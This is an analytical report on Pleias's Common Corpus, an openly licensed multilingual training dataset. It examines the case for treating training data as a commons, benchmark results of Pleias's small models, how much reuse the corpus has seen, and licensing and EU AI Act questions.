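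She has a point about languages. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for recordings and texts that no company would collect, and Pleias was a very young company when it assembled two trillion tokens. Her argument is weaker for the full stack, because chips and large training runs cost far more than datasets. Alpha Chat avoided most of that expense by using a model that Swiss public institutions had already trained.

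## Why treat training data as a commons, and does Common Corpus bear the argument out?

A data commons is a shared body of data that anyone may use and that a community or public institutions maintain. Supporters want one for AI so that people can train, check and rebuild language models from text they may legally share. Common Corpus supports a good part of their case by showing that much open text lies outside the usual web crawls, and that a small model can learn grammar from such text about as well as a Google model of similar size. It is much weaker evidence that open text alone is enough to train a competitive model, and there is little sign so far of other developers training on Common Corpus.

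### The argument

Langlais called language models "a corrosive force for the Digital Commons" in a talk that the think tank Open Future summarised in 2024. Developers take what people publish online, and site owners respond by blocking crawlers or selling access. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that terms of service now restrict crawling of 45% of C4, a widely used web dataset. Reddit has made a licensing deal with Google, and *Le Monde* with OpenAI. Open Future worries that only the largest companies can afford such deals, so publishers' copyright lawsuits may end up protecting those companies from competition.

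Pleias's alternative depends on the claim that developers can train good models without unlicensed copyrighted text. Some leading AI companies have called this impossible. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that built a similar English dataset called Common Pile, considers the companies' position self-serving, because large companies can take on the legal risk and pay for exclusive licences while small ones can't.

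Outsiders also can't fully audit or reproduce a model if its developers aren't allowed to share the training text. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) sorts datasets into three tiers of openness. In the lowest tier, the builders disclose their sources and methods well enough for someone else to make a similar dataset. In the middle tier, which includes the large filtered web crawl FineWeb, anyone can also download the data, but there is no guarantee about licences. In the top tier, which includes Common Corpus and Common Pile, the text is also openly licensed.

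The licence matters because datasets and models can be taken offline. Books3 is the best-known case, but the Dutch model GEITje was also withdrawn after complaints about its training data, and MATH, a popular test of mathematical ability, was removed from Hugging Face after a takedown notice. Researchers can no longer repeat earlier work that depended on these resources.

Training data can be audited even without open licences. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss project, relies largely on web text that isn't openly licensed, but publishes the code to recreate its training data. It also applies site owners' January 2025 crawling rules to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. Outsiders can check that model quite well today, but the main advantage of openly licensed data is that such checks should still be possible in ten years.

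### The open data paradox

Major sources of open text are hard to find online and even rarer in the leading training sets, which Langlais and colleagues call the "open data paradox." They compared Common Corpus with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb and found an overlap of less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names. This is partly because crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages, such as the abstract of a scientific article, while Pleias collected the PDF with the full text.

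The comparison leaves out FineWeb's many smaller sites, and counting pages and domains would miss copies of the same text at different addresses. Some of the gap is also deliberate, because Pleias chose sources outside web crawls. Still, the overlap is so low that Common Corpus very probably adds mostly new material to what open developers already had.

Much more open text is missing from Common Corpus. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but there is no list of them. One is hard to compile because the copyright office changed its numbering system several times and the digitised forms are full of errors. EleutherAI used a language model to help match registrations with renewals, and by January 2025 it had found roughly 500,000 books it believed were in the public domain, though it did not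 know how many had a usable scan. Pleias did not attempt this work because it lacked the legal expertise.

A book that is certainly out of copyright may still be inaccessible. Google scanned a large share of the world's digitised books with partner libraries, but it does not offer unrestricted bulk access even to those it considers public domain.

The last step of the argument is that public institutions should help find and prepare open text. Baack and colleagues suggest that the EU and public libraries certify which works are in the public domain, and that lawmakers give dataset builders time to correct licensing errors before they face legal consequences. The case for public money is strong because a company that pays to establish a book's copyright status has to share the benefit with every competitor, so few companies will do it at scale.

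### Allies with different priorities

The guidelines by Baack and colleagues came out of a meeting of 30 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and EleutherAI convened in June 2024. Langlais and Bdeir were co-authors. The group agreed on seven principles, including competition, reproducibility, language diversity and some return for the people whose data a model uses.

EleutherAI plans to leave Common Pile unchanged for years so that researchers can compare models trained on identical text, whereas Pleias wants volunteers and institutions to keep improving Common Corpus, as editors do with Wikipedia. Baack and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that this community "does not yet exist" and that a handful of people still did most of the work. Some libraries were wary because Pleias used their scans in ways they did not control. Pleias hoped to win them over with better corrections of scanned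 text, which the libraries also need.

By that account, Common Corpus was then closer to a free product with several partners than to a commons maintained by its users. Wikimedia is the most encouraging exception. Besides the help with Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation made new copies of its pages that include everything a reader sees. Older training copies often garbled that content.

Other supporters care about different benefits. AI Alliance's *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training* promotes the corpus as a basis for "secure, enterprise-grade models". Open Future is more concerned with who has power over AI and who profits from it.

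The Mozilla group, like Bdeir, puts more weight on consent than Pleias does. In its guidelines, the group asks builders to record whether owners object to AI training, to plan for removals, and to accept that some data, such as recordings by living singers, may need restricted access. But each removal makes a dataset harder to reproduce exactly.

### How well the models perform

When Baack and colleagues published their guidelines, they knew of no model trained on open data at a meaningful scale. Pleias's two models are therefore an early test of whether this can be done.

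Langlais and colleagues tested the models on three multilingual benchmarks. Each question has two options, so random guessing scores about 0.5. MultiBLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability. In XStoryCloze, the model picks the sensible ending to a short story, and in XCOPA, it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

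| Benchmark | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | XGLM 1.7B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (grammar) | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.710 | 0.699 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.518 |

Pleias 1.2B practically ties with Google's Gemma 3 on grammar, but it scores only 2.6 points above chance on story endings, compared with Gemma's 9.4. The smaller Pleias model also has the best grammar score among four models of roughly its size, but the worst scores on the other two tests. Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar but overstates their performance on the other tests.

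They also point out that Pleias 1.2B beats OLMo, another model trained on a public dataset. Its average score is higher, but OLMo's weakness is in languages other than English. On the English stories, OLMo scores 0.704 and Pleias scores 0.617, the lowest of the four models.

The old books in the corpus seem to have helped Pleias 1.2B with old languages. It scores 0.997 on Middle French grammar, against 0.847 for Gemma, and 0.925 on Latin, against 0.730. Gemma does better on Icelandic, a living language with much less text in the corpus, scoring 0.863 to Pleias's 0.767.

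These scores don't isolate the effect of the data, because the models differ in design and training too. The three benchmarks also omit factual knowledge, mathematics and programming, which most buyers would ask about first.

### How far two trillion tokens go

Pleias 1.2B was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, counting one pass over the full 2-trillion-token corpus and three passes over a filtered part of 1 trillion tokens. Qwen 3 0.6B, a model half its size from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion, about seven times as many. Matching that would take 18 passes over Common Corpus, and training on repeated text improves a model less than training on new text.

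Common Corpus has two trillion tokens. Under a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a developer makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power with about 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus would be enough for a model with 100 billion parameters. But developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model trained this way is cheap to run. Langlais and colleagues calculate that Qwen 3 0.6B was trained on 3,000 times the Chinchilla amount.

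They concede that Common Corpus is "only large enough to train small models currently", which seriously limits the argument. A developer who wants a larger competitive model would have to add other text, most likely from web crawls, and lose much of the legal certainty that made Common Corpus attractive.

### Who has reused it

If other developers trained models on Common Corpus, that would be good evidence of a working commons. GENCI credits it with a role in at least seven European models. Langlais and colleagues mention classifiers, synthetic datasets and benchmarks that people have made with the corpus, but they name no outside language model trained on it.

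Apertus, one of the models on GENCI's list, is a doubtful case. *Apertus* lists the sources for all five stages of the model's 15-trillion-token pre-training, and they include a 68-billion-token code collection from Common Pile but not Common Corpus. The Swiss team did use Pleias's ToxicCommons, a set of old texts labelled for violence and prejudice, to train filters for nine languages, and dropped the worst-scoring 5% of web documents in each. Common Corpus could still have been used in later training on long documents, but the link between Pleias's text and Current AI's chatbot, which runs on Apertus, now looks weak.

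It is unclear whether Salamandra, a model family from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, was trained on any of Common Corpus. If it was, the share must be small. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team trained its two smaller models on 12.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls, and most of the specialised sources had under a billion words each.

The French model Lucie shows why reuse is hard to trace. Its developers trained it on public-domain books and newspapers from the French National Library. They note in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) that Pleias publishes a version of both collections, but they got their copies from their own partners. Both teams drew on Gallicagram, a research tool built on the library's scans, so Lucie could have been trained on much the same text without using Pleias's version.

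No firm evidence shows that Nvidia or Anthropic trained a model on Common Corpus. Nvidia generated 5.4 million summaries of American court cases for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Common Corpus includes the same case collection, but Nvidia took it from Common Pile.

Pleias's synthetic text has a clearer record. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on 60 billion English tokens from Pleias's Synth dataset, used twice, which made up about 0.5% of the training mix. Synth is separate from Common Corpus, though, so only Pleias can count this as a success.

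The corpus may have more users than appear in these documents, since anyone can download it without telling Pleias. But the best-documented reuse so far is of Pleias's labels and artificial text.

### Licences and the AI Act

Open licences often come with conditions. About 600 billion tokens, or 30% of the corpus, are under the main Creative Commons and software licences that require credit or a copyright notice. For 75 billion of these, anyone who publishes an adapted version must also share it under the same terms. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation, or how its developers could credit millions of authors. The builders of KL3M, an American dataset of mostly government text, left out Wikipedia because any of its contributors could in theory sue.

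Pleias's best reply is that a cautious developer can filter for public-domain text alone. Doing so leaves more than half of the corpus but removes most of the recent science and code.

A recorded licence can also be wrong. For the YouTube transcripts, Pleias relies on the Creative Commons licences that uploaders chose, and some uploaders will have posted material they did not own. Baack and colleagues report that Pleias excluded no videos because of their content. EleutherAI had not checked its uploaders' licences either. The damage is limited because the whole Open Web collection, which includes the transcripts, is under 4% of the corpus. Pleias can remove a transcript when an owner complains, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

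The quality of the transcripts is also in question. Langlais and colleagues write that the text in Common Corpus "was never machine-translated", whereas Baack and colleagues describe the original video dataset as including automatic translations. Either Pleias left the translations out of the corpus, or its claim is too broad.

The copyright rules in the EU's AI Act apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, not to datasets. AI Alliance therefore overstated the case when it wrote that Common Corpus "exceeds the requirements of even the strictest regulations", such as the Act. As Baack and colleagues explain, these companies need a way to respect machine-readable objections to AI training. Common Corpus makes this much easier, since public-domain text has no owner who could object, but a company that adds a web crawl has to deal with those objections again. Privacy law is a separate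 matter, and Pleias's filter for personal data misses some.

### Old text and closed tools

Critics can fairly ask whether anyone should train a model on badly scanned newspapers full of nineteenth-century prejudice. The grammar scores are reassuring about the scans, because Pleias 1.2B did best in the languages where it depended most on old books. Prejudice is harder to rule out. Pleias filters for it, but its paper on the corpus reports no test of whether the finished models repeat it. More recent books would help with both problems, which is one reason EleutherAI puts so much work into books whose copyrights were never renewed.

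Although the corpus's sources are open, Pleias's cleaning tools also weaken its claim to full openness. Pleias built its correction tool, OCRonos, on Llama 3, so when OCRonos rewrites a damaged passage, some of the new wording comes from training data that Meta has not released. Pleias has also trained a much smaller alternative, OCRonos-Vintage, from scratch, so it could in principle remove its dependence on Llama.

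### Who gains from a free commons

Pleias accepts that large companies may gain most from free data, because they have the computing power to use all of it. According to Baack and colleagues, its answer is to make small models good enough to compete. Pleias expects French public bodies to buy these models, because such bodies must be open about the technology they use on citizens' data and many would rather not depend on American services.

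That is a sensible business plan, but it does not make large companies give anything back. Baack and colleagues ask whether these companies should help pay the libraries that scanned the books, or whether open datasets need some limits on access. Payment seems better, because public-domain text belongs to everyone and the same guidelines advise against restricting it. A large company already has its own crawls and licensing deals, so two trillion free tokens matter less to it than to a start-up or a university, and contributing to the scanning would cost it very little.
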